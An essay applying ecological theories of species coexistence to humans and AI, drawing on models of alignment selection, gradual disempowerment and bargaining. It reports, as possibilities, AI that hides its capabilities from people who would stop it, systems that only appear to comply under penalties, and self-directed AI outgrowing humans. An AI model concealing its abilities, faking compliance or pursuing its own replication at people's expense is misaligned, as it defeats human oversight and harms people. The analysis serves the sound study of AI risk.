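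Many of the model's species survived the first 50 to 100 days, roughly the length of a season. The trade-off makes them so evenly matched that exclusion is slow. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that other differences between species, such as their pigments and ability to take up phosphate, stabilise the real community, as do storage effects from resting stages that survive bad seasons. They held conditions constant in each simulation, so they didn't test whether the seasonal cycle would prevent the weaker competitors from being excluded.

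### Rare species in Antarctic lakes

*Rare Species Advantage in Antarctic Lakes* (Reynebeau, Takacs-Vesbach and colleagues, 2026) presents field evidence that rare species tend to recover. The team studied Lake Fryxell and the two lobes of Lake Bonney, which lie under three to six metres of permanent ice. The ice keeps out wind and most organisms from elsewhere, and the layers of water take more than 10,000 years to mix. The team sampled three depth layers at each of the three sites over nine summers between 2013 and 2023. They used DNA to identify 10,776 kinds of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms without nuclei), and treated each kind as a species. The samples include cyanobacteria but not algae such as diatoms.

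The researchers compared species that were already rare or common rather than making species rare. They grouped species by their share of the community and estimated how fast the species in each group grew, on average, relative to the whole community. If being rare gave no species an advantage, these estimates would not consistently decline from rare to common species.

In all nine communities, the rarest species tended to increase and the most common tended to decrease. Common species declined by 1.2% to 6.9% a year, while rarer ones grew by 6.7% to 300% a year, depending on how rare they were and where they lived. A tenfold recovery would take about 35 years at the slowest of these growth rates and less than two years at the fastest.

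Counting errors can produce the same result, because a species undercounted by chance one year will probably seem to increase the next. The researchers therefore ran controls to find the lowest abundance they could estimate reliably, which was 0.003% of the community. Immigration also seems too slow to explain the pattern, since the new species that reached measurable abundance each year amounted to no more than 1.4% of the number already known.

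This is strong evidence against purely neutral drift in these lakes. It is weaker evidence that every species coexists stably, because the estimates are averages across many species, and some rare ones could be declining towards extinction while others recover. It also does not identify the cause. Reynebeau and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with kill the winner, cycles of boom and bust, and storage effects, among others. Kill the winner is plausible because the lakes contain many viruses, but the study didn't measure whether viruses kill common species faster. The storage effect also remains possible, because even a permanently frozen lake has light in summer and darkness in winter.

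### Which observations favour which explanation?

Coexistence in a steady laboratory culture favours explanations based on extra limiting factors, because changing weather cannot be the cause. The clearest example is the cyanobacteria that coexist in white light but exclude each other when the range of colours, the proposed extra factor, is reduced to one. An equivalent test of the kill-the-winner hypothesis would remove the viruses and see whether one species took over.

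Other experiments support explanations based on fluctuations. Borics and colleagues describe one in which the ecologist Ulrich Sommer kept several species together on the same scarce nutrient by supplying it in pulses. They also report a broad consensus among phytoplankton ecologists that non-equilibrium approaches explain diversity best. The yearly shift in Lake Constance fits that view, because no single equilibrium describes a community whose best competitor changes with the season. It fits a changing set of limiting factors equally well, though, and it doesn't show that each species would recover from rarity.

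These explanations can apply together, because a cell's growth depends on nutrients, light and enemies, all of which can fluctuate. Pigments might separate a lake's species into a few groups, while viruses limit the most common species in each group and seasonal changes favour different groups in turn. Within a group, some species may be so evenly matched that exclusion takes years. Borics and colleagues describe a similar pattern, called lumpy coexistence, in which clusters of similar species persist alongside clusters that live differently.

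One mechanism can also make another more effective. If a trade-off between defence and growth leaves a species' net growth rate only 0.001 per day below its competitors', a virus or a storage effect can save the species by giving it an advantage slightly larger than this when it is rare. A species 0.1 per day behind would need an advantage a hundred times as large.

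## What it would mean for humans and AI to compete as populations

Competitive exclusion can apply to competitors that are not alive. As Bardi argues in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, natural selection needs only copying, variation and differences in how well the copies persist. AI models meet these conditions, because companies copy and adapt the ones that perform well and discard the rest. Whether the theory applies to humans and AI depends on what its terms would stand for in their case.

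### Translating the terms

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) counts AI in instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. Instances that inherit the same way of behaving, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A lineage grows when its instances earn money or attention that leads to more instances.

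| Term | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A person | An instance |
| Reproduction | Births | New instances paid for by existing ones |
| Generation | 25 to 30 years | Three months to a year, from one round of training to the next |
| Limiting resources | Food, and the land, energy and materials needed to live | Computing hardware, and the land, energy and materials needed to make and run it |
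| Exclusion | Extinction | Loss of every instance |

Land, energy and raw materials are the most plausible shared resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI might outcompete people for all three. Computing hardware directly limits only AI, because people can survive without it. Income is a claim on resources, and losing it threatens people's survival only if they have no other way to get food and shelter.

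A resource that two populations share does not necessarily limit their growth. In many rich countries, birth rates have fallen while food and energy remained plentiful, so AI's use of energy would not reduce the human population there until it made necessities scarce.

In a market, scarcity raises prices, so the advantage goes to whoever can pay the most for a resource and still cover their costs. This ability to pay plays the role that a low R* plays among plankton. If farming a hectare earns enough to pay $500 a year in rent, and covering it with solar panels for AI earns enough to pay $5,000, the panels will tend to replace the farm. But a person may own the hectare and collect the rent, and nothing comparable happens when plankton compete for a dissolved nutrient.

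### Extinction, lost work and lost influence

Humans would be excluded only if none were left. If AI did all the accounting, accountants would have lost a competition for jobs, but the human population would not have to shrink.

People could also remain numerous and prosperous while losing their influence over how society develops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining that influence, so delegating decisions for a while would not qualify. Falling employment is therefore not evidence of approaching extinction, nor is population growth evidence that people remain in control.

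Losing work can still lead to a decline in population. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But owners decided how many of these animals to breed, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children, so unemployment would have to threaten human survival in some other way, such as by making food unaffordable.

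### AI that depends on human repairs

Lo and Zhao asked when natural selection among AI lineages would favour behaviour that benefits humans. In their model, an aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed instance spends everything on its own replication. The model defines both types by their behaviour, regardless of what they want.

Helping humans slows an AI lineage's replication. The help may make humanity better able to support AI, but competing lineages share that benefit without slowing their own replication. Selection would therefore eliminate the help unless humans gave something back specifically to the instances that provided it.

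In the model, humans do this by repairing AI after failures. The instances of a lineage share infrastructure and weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so a single fault can disable all of them. Such a shock occurs in each AI generation with probability p. Humans then restore each aligned instance with probability s and each self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The average number of offspring per instance is:

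| | Normal generation | Generation with a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | m(1 − c) | s h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed | m | (1 − s) h_H + h_A |

Here m is the normal number of offspring, h_H is the number that human restoration makes possible, and h_A is the number the lineage can produce after a shock without human help.

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single disastrous generation can undo many good ones. Aligned instances are a form of insurance: they cost the lineage some growth in normal times but help it recover from shocks. If humans target their help better than chance, the share of aligned behaviour that gives the fastest long-run growth is

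f* = p/c − (1 − p) [(1 − s) + h_A/h_H] / (2s − 1)

A negative result means no alignment, and a result above 1 means full alignment.

Suppose that shocks occur in 2% of generations and that alignment uses 10% of an instance's resources. If humans restore only aligned instances and the AI lineage can't restore itself, selection favours 20% aligned behaviour. That share falls to about 8% if humans instead restore 90% of aligned instances and 10% of self-directed ones. If humans restore only aligned instances but the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as humans can, the share is about 10%. If it can restore itself at least about a fifth as well, selection favours no alignment.

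Humans can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding aligned instances in normal times. With 90% accuracy in the same example, a reward equal to 12.5% of an instance's normal yield would offset the disadvantage of alignment, and selection would favour full alignment.

### How much alignment humans need

The alignment that suits AI lineages may be too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao write the human growth rate as

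γ_H + Λ [f β₊ − (1 − f) β₋]

The first term, γ_H, is the rate at which humans would grow without AI. β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity, and f is the aligned share. Λ measures AI's influence, which rises with the number of instances per person.

If that influence can rise without limit, the aligned share must exceed β₋/(β₊ + β₋) for humans to keep growing as AI becomes more abundant. When harm and benefit are equally strong, this threshold is one half. In the example without rewards, selection favours an aligned share of at most 20%.

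Suppose that AI could grow without human help, and faster than humans would grow without AI. If human restoration capacity is fixed, then in the long run both populations grow without limit if selection favours more alignment than humans need, and the human population declines towards zero if it favours less.

An AI population that is aligned enough at first may not stay that way. Lineages may invest in restoring themselves, and if this protects them more than alignment does for the same investment, selection abruptly replaces alignment with self-reliance. A growing AI population may have to divide a limited amount of human help among more instances. People may also stop targeting their help, because targeting takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Restrictions on which AI systems can operate may also favour alignment, but that alignment may erode once the restrictions end.

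### What changes when AI can restore itself

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI population that cannot restore itself cannot drive the human population steadily to zero. As humans decline, they can repair less, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. With fewer AI instances per person, AI does less harm, and the human population can grow again. In one simulation, the two populations rose and fell in turn, much like predators and prey. The result assumes that AI's influence has an upper limit and that humans' capacity to restore AI falls to zero as humans disappear.

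This protects humans from a permanent decline to zero, but not from a catastrophic fall. The model treats population size as a continuous quantity, so humans can recover from any number above zero, but a real population could become too small to recover.

If AI can restore itself well enough to outgrow humans without their help, a shrinking human population no longer limits AI. The decline also makes matters worse for humans, because they have less help to offer, so selection favours less alignment. Humans then lose the advantage that a species needs when it becomes rare. The opposite can happen if humans grow quickly enough at first, because their greater ability to help favours more alignment.

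Chance can decide between these outcomes. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with the same parameters and starting populations but different shocks. In one, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI's growth, giving humans time to become numerous enough for alignment to pass the required level. In the other, with only one shock, AI expanded faster and humans declined towards zero. Alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 sequences of shocks.

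### What the model can and cannot tell us

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose for illustration, so none of these figures is a forecast. They assumed that AI could not restore itself. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of the combinations. This rose to 36.4% with a reward of 20% of normal yield, and to 99.7% with no reward but more favourable ranges for four parameters. The result that too little alignment leads to human extinction assumes that AI can grow without human help. The original combinations rule this out, so the remaining 97.6% of them do not represent extinctions.

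The model also assumes that self-directed AI harms humans instead of deriving that harm from competition for land or energy. Both populations can grow without limit, so no shared resource runs out. The model is therefore better evidence about how dependence affects two interacting populations than about whether competition for resources would exclude one of them.

For most of their results, Lo and Zhao assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, adjustment typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. They also assume that instances of a lineage act independently. If they all acted together, selection would favour either full alignment or none. The model also treats people's willingness to target their help as an inherited trait, although a government could change its policy much faster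 than a population evolves.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if no AI system tried to seize it. People influence economies, governments and cultures by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need their work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, who spend much of it on things they want.

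If AI could do the same work more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge might lose to companies that did not. Governments that taxed AI profits would need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare these governments to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to the public. Culture could drift too, because harmful ideologies have always needed enough living people to sustain them, and AI could spread ideas without that limit.

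Each of these losses could speed up the others. Companies could use wealth from AI to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. Government support for people who had lost their wages could also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may live well but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for resources or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. Only the absolute form resembles competitive exclusion, and the evidence for it is weaker. Oil-rich states show that governments can become less responsive when they need their citizens less, but not that the citizens die out.

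People would also have time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would understand the problem much better as it developed and could use AI to help solve it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces the danger but omit feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. *How to Count AIs* (2026) expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

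Kulveit and colleagues argue that such checks could fail. Elections might continue while AI systems made most of the real decisions, and governments might use AI to predict and suppress protest. The objection is therefore most convincing early on, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers. It shows that disempowerment is not inevitable, but people who wait for clear evidence could miss the period when resistance works best.

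### Would AI leave the Earth to humans?

Bardi starts with direct competition for land, which AI would want for solar panels and people need for growing food. In the extreme case, panels would cover the planet and leave no room for life.

Bardi expects AI to stop well short of this. Trees usually outcompete grass for light, but they cannot grow above the treeline, so grass survives there. He proposes a similar boundary between humans and AI. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live, and less well in wet forests, cloudy regions and high latitudes. He estimates that 30% to 40% of ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people.

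AI would then concentrate on space, where sunlight is stronger and never interrupted. Near the Earth, a panel in space receives 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Bardi estimates the effective advantage at ten to fifteen times. He acknowledges that AI would still need minerals and might keep mining the Earth. He expects that fewer people would remain, with scarce minerals and probably simpler technology.

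Trees cannot live above the treeline, but solar panels do work in cloudy places, which weakens the comparison. Bardi concedes that AI could cover these areas. Better conditions elsewhere do not protect a weaker competitor if the stronger one can still profit from using the weaker one's refuge. Cost also matters. If a panel in orbit collects 15 times as much energy as one on the ground but costs 20 times as much to build, launch and maintain, the panel on the ground is the better investment.

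Even if space were easier to use than the Earth, AI might want both. Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing if AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI with open-ended goals could use any resources it obtained, including those on Earth. Separation would protect humans only if AI's demand had a limit, if using the Earth took more resources than it provided, or if something prevented AI from taking it.

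### Ownership, bargaining and dependence

Most AI may never compete independently with humans. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most AI agents to act for people or organisations that control the agents' energy supply, maintenance and shutdown. If two companies' agents compete for land, the companies are the real competitors. Yang and Zhai think that agents designed for their own survival would compete with humans like a second species, but expect such agents to be uncommon because they would be risky and of little economic use. People who own AI could still use it to take resources from people who do not.

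Unlike competing algae, humans and AI can also bargain. In Mohseni's model, they divide a fixed amount of resources. Let θ be the share of its full output that AI could produce without human help. If AI does not care about humans and they cannot penalize it, it will give up at most a fraction 1 − θ of the resources in return for their help. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI, so trade can maintain their living standards only while θ is below 0.8. The threshold for survival may be different. AI with strong bargaining power might also give up less than this maximum, even while it still needs people.

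Such dependence can turn competition into mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) models mutualism with a term for mutual benefit. It also assumes that governance makes stable coexistence more likely, so the model can't be evidence that real governance would work.

Mutualism can also end. In the earlier vitamin example, the stronger competitor could not eliminate the weaker one until it had another source of the vitamin. Mohseni gives the real example of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in most complex cells, after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them dispensable. If AI needed human work less and less, humans would need some other protection, such as AI that valued their welfare or laws that still bound it.

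Unlike algae, humans can plan, so they can stop developing AI while it still depends on them. They may want to stop if they expect worse terms later and AI cannot make a binding promise to treat them well. But they would need to know how capable the AI had become. In Mohseni's model, if humans would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI that cared about them could gain by hiding its abilities.

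## Could rapid change keep AI from displacing humans?

The paradox of the plankton is that simple theory predicts one phytoplankton species will win, yet dozens persist. This offers some hope that humans could persist among AI systems that outperform them. The argument is strongest if AI develops as many specialised systems instead of a single dominant one. Rivals would hold each system back, and the best system one year might be obsolete the next. While technology, prices and laws kept changing, perhaps no competitor would stay ahead long enough to eliminate the others. Humans also have advantages that algae lack, such as being able to save, own property and make laws.

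The argument that rapid change could keep AI from displacing humans is essentially Hutchinson's, and it has the same weakness. Frequent change does not save a competitor with a lower average growth rate unless the change helps that competitor recover when it becomes rare. The argument is also harder to apply to AI because seasons recur, while AI is unlikely to go back to what it could do in 2024.

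In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species, which they say people with utopian and dystopian visions of it both tend to do. They see AI as a technology comparable to electricity or the internet. If they are right, AI would not exclude people the way one alga excludes another, but the survival of plankton would also not reassure people whose employers or governments no longer needed them. The comparison with species fits best if AI systems acquire resources mainly for their own growth.

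### When the average keeps moving

Directional change is change with a lasting trend, as opposed to fluctuation around a steady average. Most models of fluctuating environments leave it out by assuming a stationary environment, with the same mean, variance and frequency of events over any sufficiently long period. Chesson (2017), in *AEDT*, argues that real climates are not stationary and that human activity makes the assumption even less realistic.

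Chesson replaces the fixed equilibrium with a moving path, called an asymptotic environmentally determined trajectory. Populations that start at different sizes approach the same path, which depends on the species' biology and on past conditions. The path may rise, fall or approach zero, so a species that has one may still go extinct.

A population on such a path lags behind its environment. In one of Chesson's single-species models, the path reflects an average of past conditions, weighted toward recent ones. The more slowly the population can grow, the further back the average reaches. If a population can at most double each day, the conditions it reflects are two days old on average. If it can grow by at most 3% a year, they are about 34 years old on average. A human population that behaved like this could look secure for decades after the conditions that supported it had worsened.

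Species can coexist despite a trend in their average birth rates. Chesson simulated the lottery model with three species whose birth rates varied at random while their averages rose at different speeds. By midway, the starting population sizes hardly mattered. For two species with equal adult death rates, Chesson proved that the effect of starting sizes fades only if some adults survive each year and the ratio of the birth rates fluctuates around 1, so that each species has the advantage at times.

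The trend in that simulation was much weaker than the fluctuations. For the two species whose trends differed most, it changed the average difference between the logarithms of their birth rates by 0.004 per time step. The random difference in a single step was typically about 1.7, so the trend would take more than 400 steps to match it.

A stronger trend can harm coexistence. Chesson and Huntly warned in 1997 that directional change can speed up exclusion. In *A Lotka-Volterra theory of coexistence in nonstationary environments*, Li and Chesson (2014) explain that some fluctuations that don't affect coexistence in a stationary environment can favour exclusion in a nonstationary one, because differences in average competitive ability accumulate over time. This effect is smaller when species depend on different resources.

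Trends do not always favour exclusion, however. In *Responses to changing environment*, Li and Chesson (2013) considered two species whose maintenance requirements, the resources they need to sustain themselves, drift apart. The widening gap makes coexistence harder, but if the average requirement also falls, competition can follow the common species' good times more closely, which strengthens the storage effect. Cheaper food and energy might similarly lower the cost of supporting a person, but this mechanism would help only if humans and AI still did well at different times.

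### A trend that overtakes the fluctuations

The following numbers illustrate how a trend works and are not a forecast. Suppose humans and AI compete for the same limited resources. AI's yearly growth advantage, meaning its growth rate minus that of humans, alternates between 0.10 above its mean and 0.10 below it. The mean starts at zero and rises by 0.02 a year. After t years, the trend has multiplied the ratio of AI to humans by

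e^(0.01t²)

The exponent is the average advantage so far, 0.01t, multiplied by the time elapsed.

| Year | AI's mean advantage | Advantage in AI's worst phase | Effect of the trend on the AI-to-human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 | None |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.3-fold |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.7-fold |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 55-fold |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 8,100-fold |

At first, humans lead half the time. After five years, AI ties with humans even in its worst phase, and humans never lead again. But by then the trend has raised the ratio by less than a third, so population sizes would give little warning.

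If each phase lasts a year, the fluctuations never change the ratio by more than about 10%, and each phase undoes the effect of the one before. Larger fluctuations would not change the outcome. At ±0.30, humans would sometimes lead until year 15, but the trend would still multiply the ratio 8,100-fold by year 30. Similarly, when Abreu and colleagues alternated the dilution of their bacterial cultures, the result was the same as under constant dilution at the average level.

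The time the trend takes to change the ratio by a factor F is

T = √(2 ln(F) / a)

where a is the yearly rise in the mean advantage. For a thousandfold change with a at 0.02, this is about 26 years. A trend one-tenth as steep would take 83 years, only about three times as long. With a constant advantage, by contrast, a tenth of the advantage means ten times the wait.

If resources were plentiful, the human population could grow even as the ratio rose and people became a tiny share of a much larger total. People would be excluded only if AI's growth left them with less than they need. The trend could also weaken, for example if people used AI to make their own work more productive. But if AI's mean advantage levelled off at 0.10, the thousandfold change would still take only about 72 years.

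### Good years that stop coming

The storage effect could protect humans if they had recurring good periods and a way to keep some of what they gained. Power failures, chip shortages or new regulations might set AI back more than they do people. But these events could become less useful to people even if they kept happening. In Lo and Zhao's model, failures that disable many AI instances at once favour behaviour that benefits humans, but only while AI needs human help to recover.

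Savings, property and legal protections could carry people through the bad periods, as surviving adults do for a species in the lottery model. In the earlier example, a fifth of adults died each year, and the weaker species, B, could recover from rarity even though q, its birth rate divided by its competitor's, alternated between 2 and 1/4. Now suppose that a trend has halved q in both kinds of year, so that it alternates between 1 and 1/8.

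| Adult death rate d | Mean log growth with q at 2 and 1/4 | Mean log growth with q at 1 and 1/8 | Time for a thousandfold fall in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | +0.002 | −0.009 | 780 years |
| 0.2 | +0.010 | −0.096 | 72 years |
| 1 | −0.347 | −1.040 | 7 years |

When q is 1, B maintains its numbers in its best years and declines in the rest. More durable adults slow this decline a great deal but cannot reverse it, because B's growth factor exceeds 1 only if q does. When d is 0.2, a fall of only about 5% in B's relative birth rate is enough to turn recovery into decline.

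Savings have a similar limit. A household with 20 times its yearly spending in the bank can live for 20 years without any other income. If its savings earn 3% a year after inflation, they last about 31 years. At 5%, they never run out, because the returns cover all the spending. The household no longer depends on a good period to refill its savings and has a continuing claim on what the economy produces, including what AI produces. This claim could protect people for as long as they kept it and courts enforced it, but people who own nothing would need another source of income.

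Relative nonlinearity could make fluctuations harmful to humans. Beyond a certain point, more food and energy do little to increase human numbers, but the number of AI instances might grow almost in proportion to the energy available. If so, humans would resemble Armstrong and McGehee's predator whose response levels off, and AI would resemble the one whose response is linear. Humans would then do better with steady supplies than with alternating scarcity and plenty, which would favour AI. The comparison is speculative, but it shows that humans cannot count on instability to favour them.

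### Do humans and AI take turns?

Contests between people and AI can show whether the lead alternates or moves steadily in one direction, but they measure task performance, not population growth. Forecasting better than a person does not in itself give a model land or energy, or reduce the number of people. These contests matter only because better performance might help AI systems, or their owners, obtain more resources.

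*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the best forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Period | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
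| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots fell further behind in early 2025 but have since almost closed the gap, and the latest difference is small enough to be due to chance. Individual professionals still held the top four places in summer 2026, but they took six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on another test, AI has probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

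The lead may well alternate between humans and AI over the next few seasons, because small random differences decide a close contest. That would not show that humans have recurring good periods. In the example with the trend, the lead also alternates for the first five years, until the trend puts AI too far ahead for humans to catch up. It would be stronger evidence if humans kept regaining the lead after AI had moved clearly ahead.

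Anthropic compared its Claude models with human researchers at difficult points in real projects, where someone had to choose the next step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article also reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

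### Turns among AI systems

AI systems do seem to take turns in the lead. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports scores from an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly in software engineering.

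These differences might help several AI systems coexist, but they do not help humans. In Huisman and Weissing's cycle, three phytoplankton species replace one another because each grows fastest at a different stage. Suppose a fourth species arrives with a break-even level of 0.35 for all three nutrients. The highest break-even level among the original three is 0.33, and all four species have the same maximum growth rate. The newcomer therefore grows more slowly than each of the others at every moment, and it dies out however often they replace one another.

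Humans would need to be like a fourth species that has an advantage at some stage of the cycle. Otherwise, a greater variety of AI systems could make their position worse, because each new system might outperform people at something they still do best. Rivalry could still protect people if AI systems, or the companies that own them, competed for human support, but only while that support was worth competing for.

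### A refuge in a place or a kind of work

A refuge can prevent exclusion as long as humans continue to do better there than AI. In the earlier example of two patches of water, species B survived because its growth rate without competition was 0.58 per day in patch 2, while A's was 0.50. If A improved enough to grow at 0.60 per day in both patches, B would have no refuge, even though its growth rate there had not changed.

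The same applies to the cloudy and forested regions that Bardi expects AI to leave to humans. Better solar panels or another source of energy could make these regions worth taking.

Some kinds of work may also be refuges. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software between October 2025 and April 2026. People usually made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

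AI still falls short in much professional work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports AI models' scores on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. According to the article, AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade.

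In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Humans still have an advantage in this work, but it may not last. Hong and colleagues report that AI failed every task when their colleague Anson Ho earlier tried to automate his own job, but that he predicted this would change by the end of the decade.

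Even a lasting human advantage at some kind of work might not support the present population. If people remained better than AI at setting goals for projects, but one person could direct a thousand AI instances, there might be few such jobs. Everyone else would need to share in the income through family, ownership or the state.

### Delay and protection

The human population could take a long time to disappear even if it had no refuge. If it shrank by 1% a year, it would take about 690 years to fall from eight billion to eight million. It would take less time if the decline sped up, and famine could shorten it much more. Long human lives do not slow the growth of AI, which goes through a generation in a year or less.

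Institutions might also slow AI's effects on society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society can transform. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

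Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that simply extend benchmark trends, but it is weaker evidence of a permanent limit. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

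If institutions halved the trend in the earlier example, the ratio of AI to humans would rise 90-fold in 30 years instead of 8,100-fold. A thousandfold change would take 37 years instead of 26. The delay would be substantial, but the ratio would still rise. Kapoor and colleagues also don't want to preserve every bottleneck. They would like faster drug testing, for instance, and they warn that protecting the status quo for its own sake can prevent progress.

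A pause in AI development would have a similar effect, and its timing would matter. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development so that society and alignment research can keep up. Suppose a ten-year pause froze AI's mean advantage in the example. If the pause began immediately, the mean advantage would stay at zero for ten years, and the ratio after 30 years would be 55 times its starting value. If the pause began after ten years, the mean advantage would stay at 0.20 during the pause, and the ratio after 30 years would be about 400 times as high as at the start.

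Delay is worth more to humans than to plankton because people can use the time to change the rules. Requiring a two-year review of every new data centre postpones AI's expansion, but reserving land and energy for people could do more. Suppose a rule reserved enough for 500 million people, however much AI could pay for those resources. The human population might fall towards 500 million if people lost everything else. Below that number, though, there would be more than enough for each person, so scarcity would no longer drive the population down. Stable coexistence requires an advantage when rare, and the reserve would give humans that advantage even if AI outperformed them at everything.

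Such a reserve would need lasting enforcement. Governments might have less reason to maintain it if they no longer depended on people's work and taxes, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Harsher penalties would not necessarily stop AI systems from evading the rules. Lo and Zhao find that, when humans judge AI behaviour imperfectly, strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. For a reserve, that reform would include ensuring that people could still enforce it after AI had taken over most of the work.
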